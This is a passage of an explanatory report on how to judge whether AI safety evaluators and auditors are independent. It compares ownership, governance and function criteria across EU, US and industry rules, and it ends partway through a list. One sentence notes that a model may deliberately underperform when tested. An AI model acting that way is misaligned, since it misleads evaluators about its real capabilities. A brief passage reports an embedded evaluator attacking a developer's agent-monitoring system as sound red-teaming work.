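# What makes an AI safety auditor or evaluator independent: ownership, governance and function

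## What does it mean for an AI evaluator to be independent?

An AI evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI system or examines the safety practices of its developer, the company that built it. One evaluator may question a language model to learn whether it would help an amateur make a biological weapon. Others try to break the model's safeguards, or read incident logs and interview staff to see whether the developer follows its own written safety policy. An auditor is an evaluator that checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard and gives a conclusion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, distinguish verification from evaluation. Verification is confirming that a particular claim is true, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Evaluation is measuring or analysing the properties of a system or an organisation.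 An audit can include both.

Developers point to outside evaluators as evidence that their systems are safe, and lawmakers have begun to rely on them too. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of the largest developers from 2028, and California and Connecticut have set up schemes for approving private evaluators (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). People can mean different things when they call an evaluator "independent". Some mean that it takes no money from the developer. Others mean that the developer cannot dismiss or silence it, or that it can see enough of the system to reach its own conclusion.

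### Internal, contracted and uninvited work

Developers test their own systems, and their staff have a large advantage because they can see everything. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) judged internal evaluation to be more mature and robust at that time than external evaluation, but unlikely to be enough, because people who assess themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the Kalkar paper, put the complaint more bluntly at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Some companies have an internal audit department that operates at a distance from the product teams, but Brundage and colleagues do not count it as independent, whatever the company calls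 it.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from a body whose member firms are themselves developers, gives three reasons for a developer to contract an outside evaluator. The evaluator may confirm the developer's results by re-running tests or reviewing the reasoning that leads from them to a safety claim. It may examine the same claims with methods of its own choosing. Or it may supplement the developer's team with expertise or extra hands. An evaluator hired to supplement the team can do excellent work without checking anything the developer has said, so knowing that a developer "worked with third parties" tells readers little about whether anyone checked its claims.

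Kalkar and colleagues distinguish engagements that a developer only agrees to from those it commissions and pays for, and argue that the developer controls the terms of both. Most outside evaluators have also had limited access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most have worked through an API, which lets them send a model inputs and read its outputs, and have not seen the developer's live internal systems. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, was the first to try this with a leading developer. It placed one staff member at Anthropic for three weeks in March 2026 to attack part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents.

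Uninvited evaluators, such as academics or journalists, can buy an ordinary subscription, test the public product and publish the results without anyone's permission. They choose their own questions, and no contract lets the developer edit the answers. But they can't see what lies behind the product, and Brundage and colleagues warn that external information is often misleading and may not reveal major risks below the surface. Researchers who probe models may also lose their access or face legal threats, as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026).

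Contracted and uninvited evaluators are both third parties, meaning that they are neither the developer nor a buyer or user of the system. An evaluator can meet this definition whether or not anyone is pressuring it.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants have debated independence for far longer than AI researchers have, and they distinguish two kinds. Independence in fact is actual freedom from bias. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) calls this "independence of mind" in its international code of ethics, meaning a state of mind in which a person can reach a conclusion unaffected by influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance depends on what other people could reasonably believe. An auditor loses it when the circumstances are so significant that a "reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude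 that someone's integrity or objectivity had suffered. This third party is assumed to know the relevant facts and weigh them impartially, but need not be an accountant.

An evaluator can be unbiased without appearing independent, and vice versa. A tester who owns shares in a developer may be honest about its model, but outsiders have no good reason to take her word for it. A tester with no ties to the developer may still admire it so much that he explains away bad results. Rule-makers can't inspect a state of mind, so their rules mostly cover what is visible, such as shareholdings, contracts and previous jobs. These rules will sometimes exclude honest people and admit biased ones.

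IESBA sorts the dangers into five threats. The examples on the right are invented.

| Threat | How judgement goes wrong | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest influences the evaluator | The founder of an evaluation firm holds shares in the developer whose model she tests |
| Self-review | The evaluator relies on its own earlier work without judging that work properly | A firm designs a developer's monitoring system and a year later certifies that the monitoring works |
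| Advocacy | The evaluator promotes the developer's position until its objectivity suffers | An evaluator lobbies against a bill for a developer while testing that developer's model |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the evaluator too sympathetic | After two years at a desk beside the safety team, an embedded evaluator stops asking for the raw logs |
| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters the evaluator | A developer hints that a harsh report would cost the evaluator its access to the next model |

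The code does not require accountants to be free of all five threats. They must identify each threat and judge whether the reasonable observer would find its level acceptable. If not, they must remove the cause, apply a safeguard that reduces the threat, or give up the work. On this view, independence comes in degrees, so a body can be independent enough for one engagement but not for another.

### Ownership, governance and function

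Proposals for deciding which AI evaluators are independent use three kinds of criteria. Ownership criteria cover who owns the evaluator, who pays it and who holds a financial stake in the developer. For example, Brundage and colleagues recommend barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they examine. Governance criteria cover who selects and dismisses the evaluator, who sets its scope and budget, and who can block publication. Function criteria cover whether the evaluator keeps its testing separate from building, advising and selling, and whether it has the skill, access and methods to do the testing.

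The five threats map only roughly onto these families. Self-interest comes mostly from ownership and intimidation mostly from governance, while self-review and advocacy come from mixing kinds of work. Familiarity doesn't fit neatly into any family, since it can develop between people even when nothing is wrong with their contracts.

Access causes the most confusion because it is both a governance matter and a functional one. Governance covers who grants access, for how long, and who can take it away, while function concerns whether the access is enough to find the fault. A developer may open every internal system to an evaluator but keep the right to close them at any time, while a law might guarantee permanent access to an API that reveals almost nothing about how the company monitors its agents. Adan and colleagues make a similar distinction in their framework for studying who controls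 the resources behind AI evaluations, treating control of those resources and their adequacy for the task as separate questions. One of their cases is a joint testing exercise on AI agents that several governments' AI safety institutes held in 2025. Kenya had a real say in the content of the test but not the means to carry it out. Its researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no documented case of Kenya running a model.

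Funding involves both ownership (who pays) and governance (whether the funder can stop paying at will). Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as leaving control with the evaluator, because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. They count free computing credits from a technology company as giving the evaluator only partial control.

An evaluator can meet some criteria for independence and fail others, as three invented bodies show. A university laboratory takes no money from any developer and publishes what it likes, but it tests models through a public subscription. It passes on ownership, and on governance except that the developer can cancel its account, but it fails on function for any question about the company's internal systems. A charity lives on donations from people with no stake in AI and has excellent staff and extensive access, but its access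 agreement lets the developer choose the questions and approve the report. It passes on ownership and most of function but fails on governance. An inspection firm earns all its income from the developers it inspects, but a public board assigns it to them, sets its fee and scope, and is the only body that can dismiss it. The firm sells nothing else, sees what it needs to see and publishes without asking permission. It fails on ownership but passes on governance and function. Which of these bodies a lawmaker would call independent depends on which of the three sets of criteria the lawmaker has in mind.

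Not everyone counts skill and access as part of independence. The accountants' code treats professional competence as a separate principle from objectivity, which makes sense because a lack of skill is a different defect from bias. Adan and colleagues do include them. They define independent evaluation as the freedom to exercise judgement and communicate findings without undue influence from developers or infrastructure providers. They say this freedom depends on the capability to run and repeat tests and the continuity to keep going over time, and they treat all three as necessary. Their case is weaker when an evaluator simply lacks skill, which is better called incompetence. It is strongest when the developer controls the source of the evaluator's weakness. An evaluator that cannot run a test has to take the developer's word for the result, so its report is not independent in any useful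 sense, however honest the writer.

### Finding a fault and reporting it

Accounting research has a compact way of putting skill and candour on one scale. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. In symbols:

quality = P(find) × P(report, given found)

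The second factor is the chance that the auditor reports a fault it has already found, so the product is the chance that an existing fault is both found and reported. The words "as the market judges it" also tie the definition to appearance. Readers of a report cannot observe either factor and have to guess at both.

In an example with invented numbers, an outside evaluator has no ties to the developer and little access. It finds 30 per cent of serious faults and reports 95 per cent of those, so its quality, the share of all serious faults it reports, is 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. An inside evaluator works in the developer's offices, and the developer pays it. It finds 80 per cent of serious faults but reports only half of them because it fears losing the contract, so its quality is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The insider reports more faults despite being compromised, and would do so until its chance of reporting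 a fault it had found fell below about 36 per cent.

The numbers are not evidence about real evaluators, but they illustrate how access and candour combine. The outsider would gain almost nothing from more candour and a great deal from more access, while the insider would gain more from candour than from access. An evaluator with the insider's access and the outsider's candour would reach 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, nearly double the better of the two. A developer can reduce either factor. It can press an evaluator to keep quiet about a fault, or it can narrow the evaluator's access so that the fault is never found. Rules against financial ties mainly address the pressure to keep quiet.

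The formula's largest omission is false alarms. An evaluator that declares every system dangerous scores a perfect 1, because it finds and reports every fault. Suppose that 100 systems in every 1,000 have a serious fault, and that the insider wrongly raises the alarm on 10 per cent of the sound systems while the outsider does so on only 1 per cent. The insider then raises 40 justified alarms and 90 false ones, so fewer than a third of its warnings are right. The outsider raises about 28 justified alarms and 9 false ones, so roughly three quarters of its warnings are right. For a regulator who must act on warnings, the outsider is therefore more useful, even though the formula ranks the insider higher. Silence from either evaluator is also less reassuring than it seems, because it lowers the chance that the system has a serious fault only from 10 per cent to about 7.

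The formula also leaves out errors of method. An honest evaluator with full access can still measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a biology test meant to reveal whether a model could help build a weapon may only measure general knowledge of microbiology, and that hacking exercises may reward skill at puzzles. A model may also deliberately underperform when someone tests it. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses AI models, publishes corrections to its own reports when it discovers errors. This is a sensible habit in such a young field, but a score for finding and reporting would not reward it.

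DeAngelo's formula also assumes that people can recognize a breach. Financial auditors can compare the books with accounting standards, but Brundage and colleagues observe that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed audit criteria exist for the most advanced AI systems. Two competent and candid evaluators could therefore disagree about whether the same evidence shows a fault. Accounting researchers have not settled on DeAngelo's measure either. In *Measuring Audit Quality*, Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng present it alongside a competing definition from DeFond and Zhang (2014), who consider an audit better if it gives greater assurance of high-quality financial reporting. A developer that expects a serious inspection may fix its problems beforehand, and DeFond and Zhang's definition can account for this effect, which a count of reported faults misses.

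## What do laws and standards require of an independent AI auditor?

New York City wrote one of the earliest legal definitions of an independent AI auditor. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for racial and gender bias. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. Under the city's rules, the auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgement. The rules exclude anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, anyone who works for the employer or the tool's vendor during the audit, and anyone with a direct or material indirect financial interest in either company.

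Excluding people who worked on the tool is a function criterion because it stops them from judging their own work. Excluding employees and investors is an ownership criterion. The definition contains no governance criterion, so the employer or the vendor can choose the auditor, pay it, and hire a different one the next year.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues examined how employers had responded to the law. Their 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because each employer has wide discretion to decide whether its software is covered. A missing report may mean a violation or may mean that there was nothing to audit. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects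 one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most, and a common rule of thumb in US employment cases treats a figure under 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. Employers' discretion may also explain the favorable results, because a company with an embarrassing result could decide that the law didn't apply to it and publish nothing.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city agency in charge had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. With so few public audits, nobody can judge whether the city's definition kept biased auditors out. The law's more basic weakness was that companies decided for themselves whether they needed an auditor.

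### The European rules

Under the European Union's AI Act, notified bodies check certain high-risk AI systems before sale. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved to assess products against EU law. *Article 31* requires the body to be independent of the developer whose system it assesses and of any other operator with an economic interest in that system. The body must also be independent of the developer's competitors, so that it has no reason to be too harsh.

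Article 31 also sets strict rules on the body's function. The body, its senior managers and its assessors may not take a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or represent companies that do. They also may not sell consultancy that conflicts with their independence of judgement. These restrictions go further than New York's rule, which excludes only people who worked on the particular tool. The body may still use a system it has assessed if it needs the system for its own operations. It must have permanent staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI, and enough in-house skill to judge its subcontractors' work.

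On governance, Article 31 mainly regulates how the body runs itself. It requires the body to document how it protects impartiality throughout its organisation, but has no clause on who chooses the body for a job or pays its fee.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice to meet their duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code commits developers to using "independent external" evaluators as well as testing their models themselves. Its definition of independence covers both ownership and governance. The evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and must be free of the developer's control when it reaches its conclusions, with contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom.

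The code requires evaluators to have expertise in the risk at issue and experience of testing models. The developer must give them adequate access, which can include the version of the model with the fewest safety measures and the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. It must also give them enough time, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their express permission.

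These requirements are in some tension, because the developer must supply computing power, engineering support and other resources to an evaluator that must not depend on it financially or operationally. "Dependence" presumably means needing the developer's money or goodwill so much that the evaluator's judgement could suffer, since it can't mean receiving anything at all from the developer. But the definition includes no measure of dependence, such as a maximum share of the evaluator's income.

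The code also has two exemptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment. It can also proceed without one if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then count the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A stricter reading of "independent" makes this second exemption easier to use, because fewer evaluators qualify.

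The code's clearest governance rule protects evaluators' ability to publish. After a model's release, the developer must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to it. The developer may not retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing their findings if they follow rules on matters such as user data and public safety. Its disclosure procedure may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing the findings would increase the risk. The developer still writes the criteria for selecting these evaluators, but it must publish those criteria. For evaluations before release, it chooses the evaluator and explains its choice to the EU's AI Office, which oversees these models.

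The Commission can also evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), now in force, contains the final rules. The Commission recruits experts through an open call, a standing list, the Act's scientific panel or public procurement. The developer can object to an expert, but the objection is grounds for dismissing the expert only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the legal criteria. The Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It can also order the developer to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. The developer has much less control here than under the code because it doesn't choose the evaluators or set their access.

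The ownership criteria are looser. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any shared ownership, governance, management, staff or resources. It must also consider contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluation work for the Commission. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert.

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) criticised the draft of these rules on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI. Uuk objected that the draft focused on contracts and left out research funding, access to computing power and seats on advisory boards. Uuk compared the draft with the practice of two EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for a drug company in the previous three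 years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare interests from the previous five years. Both agencies publish their experts' declarations.

The final regulation keeps the draft's 12-month minimum and emphasis on contracts, and adds a declaration of interest. The words "shared resources" might cover free computing power, though not explicitly. Uuk wanted to delay strict rules because so few people outside the developers have the right skills. The proposal would let experts move directly from a developer into evaluation until August 2028. After that, a conflict of interest with any developer in the previous 12 months would automatically exclude them.

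Uuk also proposed that experts wait 12 months after an appointment before taking a job with a developer, because the hope of a job could make them lenient. The final rules on independent experts contain no such wait. The same regulation does require disclosure of later jobs in another context. When a developer faces a possible fine, its outside lawyers and technical experts may see confidential documents in the case file, and they must tell the Commission if they go on to work for the developer or a rival within three years of the investigation.

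The most detailed European limits on an auditor's business come from the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms rather than AI developers. Under Article 37, which appears in full in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, very large platforms and search engines must undergo a yearly audit at their own expense. The auditor must be free of conflicts of interest, and Article 37 sets three specific limits:

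- The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. This is a function criterion.
- It may not audit the same platform under the Act for more than 10 consecutive years. This limits the platform's power to keep reappointing a familiar auditor, so it belongs mainly to governance.
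- Its fee may not depend on the result. This is an ownership criterion, because it concerns what the auditor stands to gain.

The ban on other services covers only those related to the audit, so a large accounting firm could examine a platform's content moderation while selling it tax advice, unless the general rule on conflicts of interest prevented it. By contrast, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which governs the auditors of listed companies, bans whole categories of other services.

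Article 37 also obliges the platform to provide access to data and premises, answer questions and refrain from unduly influencing the audit. If the auditor can't examine something, its report must explain why. But the platform makes the first check of the auditor's independence, which is a weakness if the platform wants a lenient auditor. EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* describes the steps that platforms must take to verify their auditor's capabilities and independence under rules the Commission adopted in 2023.

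### American laws and bills

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require AI developers to hire an independent auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York already required developers to publish safety information. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from relying on developers' own documents to having outsiders verify them. The law applies to developers that build the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

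Kalkar and colleagues report that the Illinois auditor must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers. Competence is a function criterion, and financial independence is an ownership criterion. "Financially independent" must mean something narrower than receiving no money from the developer, because the developer hires the auditor. It could mean, for example, owning no shares in the developer or not relying on it for much of one's income, and these two readings would exclude different firms.

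The law does not name a public body to approve auditors in advance, so a developer can choose an auditor and leave the Attorney General to object later. Even if a court treated choosing a compromised auditor as a violation, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which the law begins to apply.

California's SB 813, which the governor approved in September 2026, creates a state scheme for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems. To qualify, a body must satisfy the state's Government Operations Agency that it has "expertise, independence, and documented methods". No developer has to use an IVO. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits but has no process for approving auditors.

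An earlier version of SB 813 would have given a larger role to a specialist AI standards and safety commission. According to a California Assembly committee paper, the commission would have written assessment criteria and procedures for suspending or removing auditors. It would also have set two levels of standard, one for meeting California law and a higher one for emerging best practice. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The registry comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

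Connecticut's HB 5222, which passed in May 2026, sets up a voluntary pilot in which the state can select up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess companies' AI systems against state standards. Kalkar and colleagues note that a verified company can gain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also a reason to prefer a verifier that passes everyone, so the value of verification depends heavily on how carefully the state selects the IVOs.

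Ohio is considering a voluntary licence under HB 628, which would require an IVO to show independence from the whole AI industry, a harder test than independence from a single client. The state could withdraw the licence if the IVO became less independent or its methods became obsolete, so the IVO would have to keep meeting both ownership and function criteria. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

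Congress has two proposals, neither of which had become law by October 2026. The FRONTIER AI Act (H.R. 9925), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, also provides for audits every six months, but its licences would come mainly from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

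These proposals let a public authority decide which evaluators may enter the market, which is a governance criterion. But a licence does not determine who examines a particular developer. If 10 firms hold licences and the developer can choose among them, it can still choose the one it expects to be most lenient. A licensing authority can prevent this only if it assigns the evaluators itself or checks their work closely enough to remove the lenient ones.

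The Great American draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This could make it harder for a developer to intimidate an evaluator by threatening to sue, but it would also prevent someone harmed by a careless evaluation from recovering damages from the evaluator. By contrast, Article 31 of the AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless their member state bears the liability.

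Most of the American measures focus on advanced models and catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and pay little attention to what happens when a hospital or employer uses an AI system. Kalkar and colleagues argue that this lets developers' priorities determine what evaluators look for, so that evaluation "can appear formally independent" while taking place largely on developers' terms. This is a fair criticism of how narrow the laws are, but it is less convincing as a point about independence, because a developer can't steer the auditor towards an easier subject when a statute fixes what the audit covers. The developer has more influence when neither the law nor the auditor sets the scope.

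### Standards from the field and from other industries

Brundage and colleagues address conflicts of interest more fully than most of the American laws. Besides banning shareholdings by lead auditors, they would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and would impose a waiting period on people who move between developers and audit firms, in either direction. The waiting period would apply both to former employees who review old colleagues' work and to auditors who hope a developer will hire them. The Commission's rules do not cover the second case.

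They propose standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures and methods, and could widen the scope when new issues emerged. The developer could correct factual errors through a structured process but could not influence the conclusions. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects US accounting firms.

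The paper's proposals do not forbid developers from paying their auditors, although it calls for urgent work on alternatives. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI systems, helped write the paper. They know the practical problems well, but their field would grow if the proposals became law.

Evaluators have also begun to write common rules for themselves. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluation organisations, published the AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum conditions for access and transparency, as well as independence, in third-party evaluations.

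Older industries have a more precise vocabulary. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for bodies that inspect things such as lifts and industrial equipment, divides those bodies into three types. The AI examples below are only analogies.

| Type | Relationship to the thing inspected | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| A | Separate from those who design, make, supply, own, use or maintain it | An outside evaluator that builds and sells no AI systems |
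| B | A separate part of a company that does some of these things, inspecting only for that company | A developer's internal testing department |
| C | Part of a company that does some of these things, but may also inspect for others | A firm that sells AI safeguards and also tests other companies' models |

Type C bodies must separate design from inspection, and the same person may not do both for the same item. Sharing an owner with a manufacturer counts against a type A body because common ownership usually brings influence, but the rules allow it if the owner cannot influence the outcome of an inspection. A type A body can also charge the company it inspects, so even the strictest of the three types does not rule out the developer-pays model, in which the developer chooses its evaluator and pays it directly.

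ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, covers firms that certify a developer's AI management system, meaning its policies and procedures for handling AI. It builds on a general standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which bars them from selling advice on management systems. That standard also treats two years as the minimum gap before someone who has advised a client may audit it, twice the Digital Services Act's 12 months. Both rules are function criteria meant to prevent auditors from reviewing their own work. Certification confirms that a developer has suitable procedures but doesn't establish whether its latest model is dangerous.

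### How the rules compare

The table lists the main terms of each rule. A dash means that those terms include no test of that kind.

| Rule and status in October 2026 | Ownership | Governance | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144, in force | No job with, or financial interest in, the employer or vendor | — | No part in building, distributing or using the tool |
| AI Act, Article 31 | Independent of the developer, its competitors and others with an economic interest | Internal procedures to protect impartiality | No design, marketing or conflicting consultancy; expert staff |
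| EU code of practice, voluntary | No financial dependence | Free of the developer's control; limits on blocking publication | Expertise, access and time |
| EU rules on the Commission's experts, in force | Commission considers shared ownership and recent contracts | Commission appoints and dismisses | Access up to employee level |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37, in force | No conflicts of interest; no fee that depends on the result | Ten-year limit; no undue influence | No related services for a year before or after; expertise |
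| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | "Financially independent" | — | "Competent" |
| California SB 813, enacted, voluntary | Proof of "independence" | State agency designates | Expertise and documented methods |
| California AB 1405, registration by 2029 | Standards for independence | State registry | Standards for transparency and integrity |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted pilot | — | State selects up to five bodies | Expert-led assessment against state standards |
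| FRONTIER AI Act, bill | — | Department of Commerce licenses | Assessment every six months |
| Great American AI Act, draft | — | Mainly CAISI licenses; protection from lawsuits | Audit every six months |
| Brundage and colleagues, proposal | Disclosure; no shares for lead auditors | Standard terms; auditors choose methods; oversight body | Deep expertise and access |
| ISO/IEC 17020, type A | No shared ownership that could influence the result | No shared management or contracts that could influence it | No design, manufacture, supply or use |
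| ISO/IEC 42006 with 17021-1 | — | — | No consultancy; two-year gap after advising a client |

The rules that define independence in detail rely most on ownership, backed by bans on building or advising. These ties are easy to define and fairly easy to check. But most of these rules make an exception for the largest financial tie, the audit fee. New York, Illinois and the Digital Services Act all let the examined company hire its own auditor. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying evaluators from a common fund instead.

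Governance is the least defined aspect of independence. Many of the American measures have a public authority approve evaluators, but the Commission's rules are the clearest case of one choosing the evaluator for a particular job. Few rules specify who can dismiss an evaluator partway through a job or who decides what it may examine. The rules also do little about familiarity between evaluators and developers beyond setting time limits. Kalkar and colleagues point out that evaluators and developers' staff often share social circles and ideas about which risks matter, but none of the legal definitions covers this.

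Suppose an audit firm earns 90 per cent of its income from one developer, but holds no shares in it and sells it no advice. The firm would probably pass New York's test if it audited the developer's hiring software, and it would meet all three specific limits in the Digital Services Act for its first 10 years as the developer's auditor. It should fail the EU code's ban on financial dependence. If the share were 30 per cent, it would be much less clear whether the firm breached that ban, and the developer would be the first to judge.

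## Does it matter who owns an evaluator and who funds it?

The main attraction of ownership criteria is that a regulator can check them before an evaluator starts work, because shareholdings appear in a register and fees appear in the accounts. Most people would distrust an audit firm that earned 90 per cent of its income from one developer, even before it had written a report. A regulator can't learn whether an evaluator has the courage to publish bad news until the evaluator has some to publish.

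Financial ties are also easier to measure than personal ones. Suppose a tester holds $200,000 of shares in a developer, and a damaging report would lower the share price by 5 per cent. Publishing the report would cost her $10,000. She may be honest enough to publish it anyway, but she and her critics can agree on the sum more easily than on whether she is too friendly with the developer's staff.

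Small evaluators are especially at risk of becoming financially dependent on the companies whose products they assess. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* (2025) warns that many could come to depend on these companies directly, or rely too much on regular contracts from a single one. Some assessors may also hold shares in a developer or receive bonuses linked to its financial performance.

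How to fund evaluators has become a more urgent question because developers have recently promised to use them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that six AI companies signed a document at the White House in September that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". But CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that nobody has settled how to fund these evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that they need "a viable business model".

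### Where the money comes from

The best-known evaluators are government bodies, companies or nonprofits. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI belong to governments. Irregular, Vals AI and Goodfire are commercial companies with private investors, and Anthropic bought a small stake in Goodfire in 2025. Most of the others are nonprofits, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on standards for audits. A nonprofit has no shares, so no developer can buy part of it, but it still needs income.

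METR has some of the strictest funding rules. It states on its website that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading developers, or donations made at their direction. Many of these employees own shares in their employer and could otherwise pass on the developer's money as a personal gift. According to its *Featured Research*, METR also takes no payment for assessing risks, even when it works with the developer. It promises that its report on a company will disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove.

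Donors fund all of this work. METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and its later supporters include foundations, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. This is a large sum for an evaluator, but it means that charity is paying for a service to some of the world's richest companies. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) said the grant would help it support companies, as well as governments and researchers, in running tests.

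METR does accept one thing of value from developers: "significant free tokens". Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and developers normally charge for them. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the nonprofit Epoch AI reported that running one new mathematics test on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used roughly $20,000 of computing, and that further attempts on the same problems raised the total to over $220,000. An evaluator with $71 million could pay such bills if the free tokens stopped, but a small one might have to abandon the test. Donors can help with these bills, as the grant-maker Coefficient Giving did in July 2026 when it gave Epoch $600,000 for computing, but they can't buy access to a model that the developer hasn't released.

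Epoch, which studies trends in AI and tests models, has taken a different approach from METR. It is funded mostly by donations but also does paid work for developers. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists its larger donations and its clients, and says that Epoch prefers projects that give it full editorial independence. Epoch tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidise its clients. The table compares the two nonprofits.

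| | METR | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main income | Donations, with about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026 | Donations, including about $48 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022 |
| Government sources | UK AI Security Institute; a small contract with the EU's AI Office | Consultations for a UK government department and the EU's AI Office |
| Money or computing from developers | No money, but many free tokens | Work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic |
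| Financial stakes | No gifts from employees of leading developers; discloses conflicts it can't remove | Holds some AI and semiconductor shares in a diversified portfolio |

A strict ownership test would favour METR over Epoch, whose client list and shareholdings would count against it even though it publishes both. Epoch defends holding the shares by arguing that any gains would increase its capacity in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge, and one critical report is unlikely to affect the value of a diversified portfolio much, but the shares still give Epoch a reason to want the AI industry to do well.

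### When a government should do the testing

One way to keep developers' money out of evaluations is for the state to run the tests. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems, most of them American, to try to work out when this is worthwhile. Three cover the cybersecurity of nuclear power plants, the electricity grid and government contractors. The others cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial products and large online platforms.

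Stein and colleagues describe four types of auditor. Public bodies face public scrutiny, which encourages independence, but their resources are inflexible and they tend to build skill only when the public cares about the subject. Private auditors appointed by a public authority have to do good work to be appointed again. Private auditors chosen by the company they inspect are more flexible, but they have a reason to be lenient. Internal auditors have the best access and serve private interests. Stein and colleagues stress that these types are idealised, and that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest because they also sell consulting.

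Their method for choosing among these types has three steps:

1. Look at the industry. The case for a public body is stronger when the risks are severe and hard to predict, when they fall on outsiders, and when checking a company's claims is costly or exposes sensitive information.
2. Look at how much auditing the industry needs. A public body can cope with a few large companies, but a market of many small ones may need the flexibility of private auditors.
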